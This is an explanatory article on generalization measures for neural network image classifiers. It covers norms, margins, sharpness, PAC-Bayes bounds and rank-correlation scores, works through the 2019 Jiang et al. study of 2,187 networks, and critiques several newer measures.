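# Criteria for generalization measures in deep learning: correlation with the gap, use as a training objective, and value for theory

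## The generalization gap and the measures meant to predict it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples, such as photographs labeled "frog" or "truck". The people who train the network already have those labels, so they care about how well it does on photographs that weren't used in training. Generalization is the network's ability to do well on new examples.

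Modern networks often generalize well, and classical statistics does little to explain why. Researchers have therefore looked for *generalization measures*, which are numbers computed using only a trained network and its training data that should rise and fall with the drop in its performance from training data to new data. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared about 40 of them. Some people want to use such measures to rank networks, others to train better ones, and others to develop theory. A measure can be useful for one of these purposes and not for the others.

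### Training error, test error and the gap

The *training error* of a classifier is the share of its training examples that it gets wrong. Its error on new data is the probability that it gets a fresh example from the same source wrong. Nobody can compute that probability exactly, because nobody has every photograph the source could produce. So researchers set some labelled examples aside, keep them out of training, and count the mistakes on this *test set* instead. The *generalization gap* is the difference:

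gap = error on new data − training error

A network with 100% accuracy on its training set and 90% on its test set has a training error of 0% and a test error of 10%, so its generalization gap is 10 percentage points. A network with 95% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy has a gap of 5 points, although it does just as well on new photographs.

Large networks often reach a training error of zero or nearly zero, which researchers call interpolation. The gap then equals, or nearly equals, the test error. The best-known example comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and then trained the same networks again with all the training labels replaced by random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labeled a truck. The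 networks could fit these labels only by memorizing them, and they did. The table gives some of the results, with the gap calculated. Inception is a network design for images, and the fully connected network is a simpler design with three hidden layers.

| Network and labels | Weights | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, true labels, randomly cropped pictures | 1,649,402 | 100% | 89.31% | 10.69 |
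| Inception, true labels | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 14.25 |
| Fully connected, true labels | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 47.61 |
| Inception, random labels | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 90.22 |

All four networks look identical on their training data. With random labels, test accuracy is about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

When a network doesn't fit its training data perfectly, a small gap doesn't imply good performance. On a ten-class image task, an untrained network with random weights classifies about one in ten training images correctly, and about one in ten new images. Its gap is close to zero, but it does no better than guessing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if a classifier is fixed before the sample is seen, its training error is an average of independent trials, so it settles near the true error, just as the share of heads settles near half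 in a long run of coin tosses. The gap opens only because training fits the weights to the particular examples in the sample.

A small gap does not guarantee good performance. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) make the same point about classical theory in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, since its theorems limit the gap but don't determine how low the training or test error is. Choosing networks by their gap alone would favor one with 75% training accuracy and 74% test accuracy over one with 100% and 90%. The usual remedy is to compare only networks that fit their training data about equally well. Jiang and colleagues did this in their 2019 study by stopping every network at the same training loss (the quantity that training reduces). If they had stopped each network after a fixed number of steps, some would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss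 alone could have predicted much of the gap.

### What a measure may look at

*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) defines a complexity measure, the older name for a generalization measure, as a rule that takes a network and its training set and returns a non-negative number. Lower numbers should go with smaller gaps. Jiang and colleagues allow the rule to depend on the trained weights, the training data and the training algorithm, but not on held-out examples. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) allows the most inputs, since the rule can use the complete record of a training run, including the weights and gradients at every step.

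Many measures come from a theorem that bounds the gap. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, use "bound" and "measure" interchangeably, since the two differ mainly in whether they have a formal guarantee. They call measures of the finished network "post-mortem" measures. Only the order of the values matters for ranking networks, so squaring every value doesn't change the ranking.

A useful measure must distinguish networks that have the same training error but different test errors. Neyshabur and colleagues produced such networks deliberately by training on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures plus a "confusion set", of varying size, made up of further pictures with random labels. Every network classified the 10,000 pictures without error, but test error rose with the size of the confusion set. Such differences also arise without deliberately mislabeled data. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret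 and colleagues, 2020), a call for entries in a contest to predict generalization, reports that networks of the same design, all with 100% training accuracy, can differ by up to 20 percentage points in test accuracy depending on settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the batch size (the number of examples per step).

### Why a test set does not make measures redundant

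An obvious objection is that a test set already gives the answer, and gives it very well. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) sets out the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new data exceeds the error on $n$ held-out examples by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 10,000 held-out images and 99% confidence, this limit is 1.6 percentage points. Bounds computed from training data alone are almost always looser, as another thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), acknowledges. If the only goal is to evaluate one particular network and labelled data are plentiful, a test set is the better tool and a generalization measure adds little.

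A researcher who trains one network with a batch size of 32 and another with 512 can use a test set to see which did better. The two error rates don't explain the difference or predict how a network twice as wide would do. Dziugaite and colleagues propose treating any systematic rule for predicting generalization as a theory that can be tested. The test-set estimate is precise, but it does badly as a theory because it depends on every detail of the learned weights and the data, and they describe it as "essentially silent". At the other extreme, they place explanations based only on the network's architecture, which ignore those details and make wrong predictions. They argue that a satisfactory theory has to lie between these extremes, giving up some precision to depend on less information.

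There are also practical reasons to predict the gap without a test set. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, points to settings where labelled data are too scarce to spare any for testing. Test error also cannot serve as a training objective, because a test set used in training no longer measures error on unseen data.

### Counting parameters, and why it failed

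The oldest family of measures looks only at the size of the network. One can count the weights, or compute the *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of examples that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. (The definition is for two-class problems; there are extensions to more classes.) For networks built from the common on-off units known as ReLUs, Neyshabur and colleagues give it as roughly

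VC dimension ≈ depth × number of weights

up to logarithmic factors. A low value should mean a small gap because a class that cannot fit arbitrary labels can only fit the training set if there is a real pattern in it. The logic works well for simple models. A linear classifier with 100 inputs has a VC dimension of about 100, and after a perfect fit to 10,000 examples its gap is on the order of 100/10,000, or one point, if one ignores constants and logarithms. The two counts are not always interchangeable, however. Sterkenburg and colleagues recall the textbook case of the curves sin(αx), a family with a single adjustable parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

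In the random-label experiment, Inception has about 33 weights for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, so the reasoning used for the linear classifier gives no usable limit on the gap. The number of weights and the VC dimension, like any quantity that depends only on the architecture, are the same whether the labels are true or random, but the gap rises from 14 points to 90. The number of weights also fails to rank different architectures by their gap. The fully connected network in the table has only 5% more weights than Inception but more than three times the gap. Neyshabur and colleagues found that on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training data, and networks with more units had lower test error. This is the opposite of what the number of weights would predict.

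Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the small gap can't be attributed to the training algorithm reaching only a small class of the functions a large network could express. If the reachable class were small in the classical sense, the gap would also have to be small on random labels, and the failure to learn them would appear as high training error. But training error on random labels was zero. Whatever keeps the gap small on true labels must therefore involve the particular weights that training finds for them, and the remaining families of measures are all attempts to describe some property of those weights.

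### Norms and margins

A norm measures size, and the simplest *weight norm* is the sum of the squares of all the weights. This measure is well justified for linear classifiers. Dziugaite and colleagues discuss the support vector machine, which picks the separating boundary farthest from the nearest examples. The size of its weights and the spread of the data give a bound on its error that doesn't depend on the number of inputs. Researchers hope that something similar holds for deep networks, where small weights should leave the function less room to bend around individual examples.

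A *spectral norm* is the largest factor by which one layer of weights can stretch its input. The usual measure multiplies the squares of these factors across the layers:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{d} \lVert W_i \rVert_2^2$$

where $W_i$ is the weight matrix of layer $i$ and $d$ is the number of layers. A low product means that a small change in the input can only cause a small change in the output, so the network cannot swing wildly between one training example and its neighbours. That intuition is incomplete, though. Neyshabur and colleagues show that a limit on this sensitivity alone leads to a capacity that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, which for images is hopeless.

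The *path norm* is unaffected by a kind of rescaling that changes a ReLU network's weights but not its function. For example, if a hidden unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, multiplying the first by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises the sum of squared weights from 2 to just over 100. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from an input to an output and adds up the products. In the example, the product is 1 before and after the rescaling. In practice, one computes the norm by squaring all the weights, feeding in an input of ones, and summing the outputs. A low value means that no collection of paths amplifies its input much, however weight size is distributed across layers.

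Norms have a further problem, which is the reason margins come in. The standard training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the network's scores grow, even after every training example is right. The weights can therefore grow for as long as training continues, and Neyshabur and colleagues warn that the norm then mostly records when somebody stopped. The *margin* of an example is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. If a picture of a cat scores 7 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", with everything else lower, the margin is 3. To summarize a whole training set, Jiang and colleagues take the margin $\gamma$ that 10% of the examples fall below, and use

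$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}$$

as the measure. A low value means that most training examples are right with room to spare, so that a new example slightly different from them should still land on the correct side. By itself this is easy to fake: multiply the last layer's weights by ten and the margin of 3 becomes 30, with no prediction changed. Dividing a norm by the squared margin cancels the inflation, and most norm-based measures have such a version. (Mouton uses "margin" in a related sense, the distance from an example to the nearest point where the network's decision changes.)

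### Sharpness and PAC-Bayes bounds

Sharpness is about what happens when somebody nudges the weights. In a version that Neyshabur and colleagues take from earlier work, it is approximately

$$\max_{\nu}\ \hat L(w+\nu)-\hat L(w)$$

where $\hat L$ is the training loss, $w$ the trained weights, and $\nu$ a nudge whose size may not exceed a small fixed fraction of each weight plus a constant. Low sharpness, or flatness, should mean a small gap because the loss on new data is a slightly distorted copy of the training loss. In a wide valley a little distortion does no harm, whereas at the bottom of a narrow crack it might. Jiang and colleagues also turn the question around and find the largest relative nudge $\alpha'$ that keeps training error at or below 10%, which gives the measure $1/\alpha'^2$. *Flatness After All?* (2025) uses measures built from the curvature of the training loss and compares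 them with cross-validation, in which one holds out each part of the data in turn.

Sharpness also has the scaling problem, since rescaling the weights can change it. Neyshabur and colleagues found that smaller networks trained on random labels were less sharp than those trained on true labels, although they generalize worse. They concluded that sharpness needs to be combined with a norm, as it is in PAC-Bayes bounds.

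These bounds concern a cloud of networks instead of a single one. Before seeing any data, one fixes a probability distribution $P$ over weights, the prior. After training one chooses another distribution $Q$, the posterior, typically the trained weights plus random noise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of $m$ training examples,

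$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(m/\delta)}{2(m-1)}}$$

where the gap is the average over networks drawn from $Q$. A low divergence should mean a small gap because weights that have barely moved from a choice made in advance cannot have absorbed much of this particular training set.

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a divergence of 500 limits the gap to about 7 points, and a divergence of 5,000 limits it to about 22. At a divergence of 100,000 the limit is 100 points, which excludes nothing, and researchers call such a bound vacuous. When $Q$ and $P$ are the same, the divergence is zero and the limit is 1.2 points. This is the case of the untrained network, which has a tiny gap but is useless as a classifier.

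If $P$ and $Q$ are Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, centred on the starting weights $w_0$ and the trained weights $w$, the divergence is $\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$. This links the bound to norms through the distance between the two sets of weights, and to sharpness through σ. A flatter network allows a larger σ before its average training error rises, which makes the divergence smaller. Strictly, one cannot choose σ after looking at the data, so Jiang and colleagues search a list of fewer than 20,000 values fixed in advance, which adds only about 10 to the bound's numerator.

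### Measures from the training process

A last family uses the course of training. *Gradient noise* is the most straightforward member. For each training example there is a gradient, the direction in which that example alone would push the weights, and the measure is

gradient noise = variance of these gradients across the training set

either after one pass through the data or at the end of training. Low noise at the end should mean a small gap because no single example is still pulling the weights its own way, which is itself a kind of flatness. Another candidate is the number of steps the network needs to reach a given loss. Here even the expected direction is in doubt. One line of theory holds that quick training leaves less opportunity to overfit, while Jiang and colleagues also cite evidence that some of the faster optimizers produce networks that generalize worse.

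### Three things to ask of a measure

In the 2019 study, Jiang and colleagues list three ways to compare the many candidate measures, each corresponding to something people want from a measure. Researchers can prove a bound from each measure and see how tight it is, add the measure to the training objective and see whether the resulting networks do better, or compute it for many trained networks and see whether it correlates with the gap. Jiang and colleagues used the third method in their own experiments.

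The correlation criterion requires that, of two trained networks, the one with the lower value of the measure has the smaller generalization gap. The organizers of the 2020 competition, also led by Jiang, asked for this across every pair of networks in a collection. Such a measure would help with model selection, choosing among several trained networks. It would also help with architecture search, the automated search for good network designs, because no data would have to be held out for the validation set that usually guides such choices.

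A measure is useful as a training objective if pushing it down during training improves performance on new data. The organizers also suggest that a differentiable measure, whose slope training can follow, might act as a *regularizer*, a penalty that steers training away from solutions that fit the examples but generalize badly. This criterion is stricter than correlation in one respect, because a measure can correlate with the gap without affecting it.

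Value for theory is harder to define precisely. A measure that yields a tight bound would meet this criterion, but so might one that gives theorists a useful quantity to reason about. According to Neyshabur and colleagues, a measure can fully explain generalization only if low values ensure a small gap and the networks people train in practice have low values. The second condition requires that the training algorithm favour such networks and that real data allow them.

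## Rank correlation with the gap across many models

To meet the correlation criterion, a measure only has to rank trained networks in the right order by their gaps. Its values are usually far from the gaps themselves. A path norm of 40 million doesn't correspond to any number of percentage points, and most bounds, which are expressed in percentage points, exceed 100%. Predicting gaps from such values would require fitting a curve to networks whose gaps are already known, and the curve might not suit other networks. Jiang and colleagues list this dependence on fitting among the weaknesses of an earlier study of margins, also led by Jiang, in which some measures contained parameters learned from the networks under study.

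Rank correlation needs no fitting, and someone choosing one of twenty trained networks needs only their order. Theory often provides no more than an order. Neyshabur and colleagues call their own way of comparing capacities "a very crude yardstick", good enough for trends.

### Kendall's τ

The usual score is a rank correlation that Kendall introduced in 1938. One goes through every pair of networks and checks whether the one with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap. If it does, the pair is concordant. If it has the smaller gap, the pair is discordant. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ networks,

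$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

A perfect ranking gives 1, a perfectly reversed one gives −1, and a measure unrelated to the gap gives a value near 0. When a measure has the same value for both networks in a pair, the pair counts toward neither $C$ nor $D$ but stays in the denominator, so a measure that never varies scores exactly 0.

It is easier to picture τ as a share of pairs. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, gives the conversion, which holds when there are no ties:

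$$\tau = 2\times(\text{share of pairs in the right order})-1$$

A τ of 0.6 therefore means that 80% of pairs are in the right order, and a τ of 0 means 50%, as expected from random ordering. Every misordered pair lowers τ by the same amount, whether the two networks' gaps differ by a tenth of a point or by ten points.

Suppose someone trains six networks, with depth 8, 4 or 2 and batch size 32 or 128, and computes a measure for each.

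| Depth | Batch size | Gap (points) | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 10 | 2 |
| 8 | 128 | 11 | 1 |
| 4 | 32 | 14 | 4 |
| 4 | 128 | 15 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 18 | 6 |
| 2 | 128 | 19 | 5 |

Six networks make 15 pairs. In 12 of them the depths differ, and the measure has the right order every time, since both its values and the gaps rise as the networks get shallower. In the other three pairs only the batch size differs. The gap is one point larger at batch size 128, while the measure is lower there by one, so all three pairs are discordant. Hence

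$$\tau=\frac{12-3}{15}=0.6$$

### The granulated coefficient Ψ

A τ of 0.6 looks respectable for a measure that is wrong about batch size in every single comparison. Jiang and colleagues noticed that a measure can earn a high τ in this trivial way, and they proposed a second score, the *granulated* Kendall coefficient. It compares only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter. For hyperparameter $i$, one fixes all the others, computes τ within the small group of networks that remains, and averages over the $m_i$ possible ways of fixing the others. Ψ is the average over all $k$ hyperparameters:

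$$\psi_i=\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{\text{settings of the others}}\tau\big(\text{networks differing only in } i\big),\qquad \Psi=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\psi_i$$

In the example, fixing the batch size at 32 leaves three networks with gaps 10, 14, 18 and measures 2, 4, 6, so τ is 1. Fixing it at 128 leaves gaps 11, 15, 19 and measures 1, 3, 5, and τ is 1 again. The average for depth is therefore 1. Fixing the depth leaves two networks each time, always in the wrong order, so the average for batch size is −1. Then

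$$\Psi=\frac{1-1}{2}=0$$

Which score is more useful depends on the purpose. Picking the network with the lowest value of the measure gives depth 8 and batch size 128, a decent choice whose gap of 11 points is one point worse than the best of the six. But anyone who used the measure to explain what batch size does would get the direction of its effect wrong. Ψ gives both hyperparameters equal weight, even though each step in depth changes the gap by four points and each step in batch size by only one.

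Ψ also omits the six of the 15 pairs here that differ in both depth and batch size. The share of omitted pairs grows quickly with more hyperparameters. In a grid of seven hyperparameters with three values each, every network differs in exactly one setting from only 14 of the 2,186 others, so Ψ uses about 0.6% of the pairs. A measure can do well on those pairs and badly on the rest, or the other way around, so it's worth reporting both scores.

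### Studies before 2019

In 2017, Neyshabur and colleagues asked whether a measure could account for three observations that the number of weights cannot explain, but they did not compute rank correlations. The measure should be higher for a network trained on random labels than for the same network trained on true labels. It should fall as a network gets wider, if test error falls too. Among networks with the same architecture, the same training set and no training errors, it should be lower for those with lower test error.

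They tested the first requirement on a VGG network, a standard design for images, trained on parts of CIFAR-10. Four norm-based measures, each divided by the squared margin, were all higher for random labels than for true ones, and the difference grew with the number of training examples. They tested the third requirement on the "confusion set" networks. The norms generally rose with test error. Sharpness did badly, but sharpness combined with a PAC-Bayes divergence did better.

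Width was the hardest factor for the measures to explain. On handwritten digits, the norm-based measures fell as the network grew to 128 hidden units, as they should. Beyond that, the plain weight norm and one version of the path norm rose, although wider networks still had lower test error. The squared-weight path norm seemed to avoid this problem only when the number of hidden units, a factor in the theorem that justifies it, was left out. The combination of sharpness and divergence also failed beyond 128 units. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that none of the measures they examined explained everything.

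These experiments used few networks, and most changed one thing at a time. Jiang and colleagues later objected to random labels in particular, because they change the dataset artificially. A measure that separates clean data from corrupted data may be unable to rank networks that people would actually train.

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained thousands of fully connected networks, including 2,160 that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. The networks varied in width, depth, type of hidden unit, initialization, optimizer, learning rate and batch size. The paper compares two measures of how sensitive a network is to its input. The first is the *Jacobian norm*, the size of the matrix of derivatives of the class probabilities with respect to the pixels, which indicates how much the probabilities change when the image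 changes slightly. The second is the number of hidden units that switch on or off as an image shifts sideways.

The Jacobian norm rose and fell with the gap on all the image datasets tested, but the switch count did not, because larger networks have more units that can switch. Both measures were averaged over test images without their labels, which is slightly more information than a generalization measure is supposed to use. Training loss predicted generalization poorly. The network that generalized best had a training loss many orders of magnitude higher than that of some networks that generalized worse.

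Their other experiment anticipated the idea behind Ψ. They trained pairs of networks that shared every setting except one: true or random labels, with or without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images), ReLUs or another type of unit, small batches or the full dataset at every step. The Jacobian norm moved in the same direction as the gap in all four comparisons, and the switch count did so in all but the last. Novak and colleagues tested only one family of measures, and only on fully connected networks, so their results don't show how the many other candidates compare.

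### The 2,187 networks of Jiang and colleagues

Jiang and colleagues wanted to compare about 40 measures on the same networks. They chose seven hyperparameters that people believe affect generalization and gave each three values.

| Hyperparameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 |
| Dropout (chance of switching off each unit during a training step) | 0, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Depth | 2, 4 or 8 blocks of three layers |
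| Width | 192, 384 or 768 channels per layer |
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum, Adam, RMSProp |
| Learning rate | three per optimizer, e.g. 0.1, 0.032 and 0.01 for SGD |
| Weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) | three per optimizer, from 0 up to 0.0003 or 0.0005 |

The combinations give 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks, all trained on CIFAR-10. The experiment was repeated five times and run once on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, for more than 10,000 networks in total. The scores barely changed between repeats.

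To keep the training loss from predicting the gap, they stopped training when cross-entropy reached 0.01 and discarded the networks that never got there, fewer than 5% of the total. They used the loss rather than the training error because the error is noisier during training and cannot distinguish networks once it reaches zero. They estimated the loss from 100 random batches, so the final values varied slightly around 0.01. These small differences still correlated with the gap, with a τ of 0.149 and a Ψ of 0.147 for cross-entropy.

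They left out data augmentation for a related reason. Networks trained with it often failed to reach a loss of 0.01, and they consistently generalized better than the others. Any measure that reflects training error would then have ranked many pairs correctly just by separating networks trained with augmentation from those trained without it. Leaving it out made the experiment less realistic, since people normally train image classifiers with augmentation. All the networks used batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. Jiang and colleagues merged it into the neighbouring weights before computing any measure, because of the scaling problem that affects sharpness.

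#### What counts as a good score

The networks in the collection often have similar gaps, so even a good predictor will rank some pairs wrongly. To find out how many, Jiang and colleagues built a "noisy oracle", which ranks the networks by their true gaps plus random noise. With a noise level of 2 percentage points, the oracle reaches a τ of 0.714 and a Ψ of 0.487. At 5 points, these fall to 0.438 and 0.256. The oracle's Ψ is lower than its τ because two networks that differ in just one setting tend to have similar gaps, so a little noise can reverse their order. A measure with a Ψ of 0.5 therefore does about as well as the true gap with 2 points of noise added.

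They also scored rules of thumb, such as "more dropout, smaller gap", each on the hyperparameter it concerns. Dropout ordered the gaps almost perfectly when the other hyperparameters were fixed, with a τ of 0.969. The rules for depth (0.909), weight decay (0.735), learning rate (0.733) and batch size (0.652) did well too. Width (0.171) and the choice of optimizer (−0.055) had little consistent effect.

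#### Results

The table gives the main scores on CIFAR-10, along with the average τ for three of the seven hyperparameters.

| Measure | Batch size | Dropout | Depth | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.909 | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral bound | −0.262 | −0.762 | −0.908 | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Path norm | 0.252 | 0.270 | 0.934 | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.526 | −0.076 | 0.546 | 0.293 | 0.360 |
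| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.570 | 0.148 | 0.824 | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Final gradient noise | 0.452 | 0.119 | 0.141 | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Oracle, 2 points of noise | 0.380 | 0.657 | 0.717 | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The number of weights scores zero on batch size and dropout because neither changes it. On depth, it ranks networks in almost exactly the wrong order, because deeper networks have more weights but had smaller gaps. The spectral bound, which is based on the product of the layers' spectral norms, ranks networks in the wrong direction on all seven hyperparameters and orders only about 23% of all pairs correctly. Reversing its sign would make it the best predictor in the table, with a τ of 0.537. But according to the theory behind the bound, large spectral norms allow large gaps, so the reversed version would have no justification.

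Some of the other norms failed in ways that are harder to explain away. Dropout usually reduces the gap, but it also made the weights larger, so the plain weight norm has a τ of −0.516 on dropout. The distance between initial and trained weights has a τ of −0.833 on dropout and an overall Ψ of −0.341, which contradicts theories in which solutions closer to the starting point generalize better. Jiang and colleagues suspected that weight decay was the cause, because it pulls weights toward zero instead of toward their starting values, but the correlation stayed negative among networks trained without it.

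Magnitude-aware sharpness, the $1/\alpha'^2$ measure from the first section based on relative perturbations of the weights, did best. Its τ of 0.484 means it orders about 74% of pairs correctly. Its Ψ is slightly higher than that of the oracle with 2 points of noise, but its τ is far below that oracle's 0.714 and only a little above the 0.438 of the oracle with 5 points. The measure predicts the effect of one change well but is much worse at comparing networks that differ in several ways at once.

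On learning rate and weight decay, magnitude-aware sharpness (0.762 and 0.741) is about as accurate as the corresponding rules of thumb. It is worse on batch size and depth, and far worse on dropout (0.148 against 0.969). It clearly beats the rules only on width and optimizer, where the rules hardly work. However, each rule covers a single hyperparameter and relies on earlier experiments for the right direction, whereas sharpness is one measure that applies to all seven hyperparameters.

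The sharpness results also show that a tighter bound does not always rank networks better. Jiang and colleagues compared a bound based on the worst perturbation with a PAC-Bayes bound based on random ones. The worst-case bound should always be larger, and therefore looser, but it ranked the networks better, with a τ of 0.400 against 0.293 and a Ψ of 0.398 against 0.360.

Final gradient noise correlated positively with the gap on every hyperparameter, though never strongly, and Jiang and colleagues believed they were the first to observe this. The inverse margin correlated only weakly, and the sign is in doubt because its Ψ is 0.121 in the main table of their paper and −0.121 in the appendix.

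#### How far depth alone can go

Jiang and colleagues justify Ψ with a hypothetical measure that captures a network's depth perfectly and is random among networks of equal depth. On their CIFAR-10 networks it would have a τ of 0.362 and a Ψ of only 0.11. τ is high because two thirds of all pairs in the grid differ in depth. The measure orders half of the remaining pairs correctly, which adds nothing to τ on average, so a τ of 0.362 implies that it orders about 77% of the pairs with different depths correctly. Ψ is low because depth is just one of seven hyperparameters and the measure carries no information about the other six.

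The path norm's τ of 0.373 is almost no evidence that it captures more than depth, since a measure that only counts layers would come within about 0.01 of it. Its Ψ of 0.311 is the evidence that it does capture something more. The problem is worse on SVHN, where depth alone gives a τ of 0.624, higher than magnitude-aware sharpness (0.568) and the path norm (0.563).

Depth alone can change the sign of a measure's overall τ, as two of the simplest measures show. One multiplies together the squared size of each layer's weights, and the other corrects this product for the number of layers. The two rank networks of the same depth identically, so their scores on the other six hyperparameters match to three decimals. On depth, the first scores −0.909 and the second 0.913, which moves the overall τ from −0.297 to 0.418.

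Ψ reduces this distortion but does not remove it. A hyperparameter may change both the measure and the gap without the measure influencing the gap. Jiang and colleagues call Ψ only a small step toward identifying causes, and add a score based on conditional mutual information to get closer. Ψ is also an average over hyperparameters, so a measure can score well while failing badly on one of them.

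### The choice of networks decides the score

A measure's rank correlation with the gap depends on which networks are compared. In the 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues, the number of weights has a Ψ of −0.154. This is an average over seven hyperparameters, five of which leave the number of weights unchanged and so contribute 0. If the study had varied only depth and width, the same per-hyperparameter scores would give (−0.909 − 0.171)/2 = −0.54. If it had varied only the other five, Ψ would be 0.

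Sharpness is just as sensitive to which hyperparameters are varied. Its reputation as a predictor of generalization began with experiments on batch size, and the worst-case sharpness bound scores 0.542 on batch size and 0.716 on learning rate. A study could honestly report success, with a Ψ of 0.63, by varying only those two hyperparameters, or report −0.359 by varying only dropout.

*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) uses Ψ instead of one correlation over all runs, because large changes in architecture or hyperparameters can dominate a single score. It treats the ranking as a first screening and extends it to the harder problem of predicting errors on test images that differ systematically from the training images, such as corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. One of its targets is the usual difference between training and test performance, with the shifted images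 as the test set. Another leaves out training accuracy, so that it reflects only how much the shift reduces performance.

### Newer measures that rest on correlation

Several papers since 2025 report higher correlations than anything in the 2019 study. *Flatness After All?* proposes the *soft rank* of the loss curvature. At a minimum, the training loss curves upward by different amounts in different directions. If $h_1, h_2, \dots$ are these curvatures and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay, then

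$$\text{soft rank}=\sum_j \frac{h_j}{h_j+\lambda}$$

Each direction contributes nearly 1 if its curvature is much larger than $\lambda$ and nearly 0 if it is much smaller, so the sum is roughly a count of the directions that the data determine. With $\lambda=1$ and curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01, the soft rank is 0.99 + 0.50 + 0.01 = 1.5. Doubling the largest curvature to 200 barely changes the soft rank, but it raises the trace, which is the sum of the curvatures, from about 101 to 201. A theorem also links the soft rank to the expected gap in loss for large samples and networks whose predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, under some further assumptions.

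The reported τ is 0.84 for the soft rank, 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for the largest single curvature. If there were no ties, 0.84 means that 92% of pairs were in the right order. But a high score is easier to get with these networks than it was in 2019, because the collection pools three datasets of very different difficulty, three architectures, and training sets of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 examples, all of which can change the gap a lot. The networks are small, and their inputs are shrunk to 7 by 7 grey pixels. They were trained for 200,000 steps instead of to a common loss, so some may have fitted their data much better than others.

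Weight decay is the biggest worry, because $\lambda$ appears in the soft rank's formula. The soft rank falls when $\lambda$ rises even if the curvatures stay the same, and stronger weight decay usually shrinks the gap too. In the experiments, $\lambda$ spans seven orders of magnitude, up to 100,000 divided by the number of training examples. For 5,000 examples that is 20, compared with at most 0.0005 in the 2019 study. Such a strong penalty probably prevents a network from learning much, and a network that has learned nothing has a gap near zero. The trace and the largest curvature don't contain $\lambda$, so comparing the soft rank with them partly tests how much knowing the weight decay helps. The soft rank may still be a good measure, but judging that would require Ψ and a score for $\lambda$ alone, and the paper reports neither.

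The paper tests the limits of its results by sorting the networks by a sign of overfitting and computing τ within a sliding window that covers half of them. The correlation drops as overfitting increases, and it drops most for the soft rank. This is a serious limitation because heavily overfitted networks are the ones whose gaps people most need to predict.

Florindo and Misturini (2026), in *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks*, start from the path that the weights take during training. They model it as a random process with many small steps and occasional large jumps. A parameter $\alpha$ describes the jumps: at $\alpha=2$ the steps follow an ordinary bell curve, and lower values mean that large jumps are more common. To estimate $\alpha$, they record how the logarithm of each weight changes between epochs (passes through the data) and take the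 Fourier transform of the distribution of these changes. Its squared size at frequency $u$ is

$$|\phi(u)|^2=\exp\left(-2|\sigma u|^{\alpha}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale of the changes. Taking logarithms twice gives a straight line with slope $\alpha$, and this slope, which they interpret as a fractal dimension, is the measure.

They report a τ of 0.680 on CIFAR-10, 0.672 on SVHN and 0.551 on MNIST, and describe these as the highest coefficients on all three datasets. But in their own table, one of the PAC-Bayes measures reaches 0.676 on SVHN. On MNIST, the lead over the next-best measure, another PAC-Bayes measure, is only 0.005.

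A difference this small means nothing if there are few networks. Florindo and Misturini don't state how many they trained, but readers can work it out from the coefficients. With 18 networks there are 153 pairs, so without ties τ must be an odd number divided by 153. Most of the MNIST coefficients have this form (0.516 is 79/153, for example). The same method gives about 21 networks for SVHN and 29 for CIFAR-10. With 18 networks, correcting a single discordant pair raises τ by 0.013, more than twice the lead on MNIST. For unrelated rankings of 18 networks, τ has a standard deviation of about 0.17. The lead on CIFAR-10, 0.680 against 0.613, is larger but still amounts to only about 14 of 406 pairs. The paper doesn't report Ψ either, and it doesn't list which hyperparameters varied.

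In the same table, the path norm, an older measure, has a τ of −0.369 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.373 on that dataset in the 2019 study. The networks are different (they include a modified AlexNet, an older image design), and that may be enough to reverse the sign of a moderate correlation. With so few networks, chance may also play a part.

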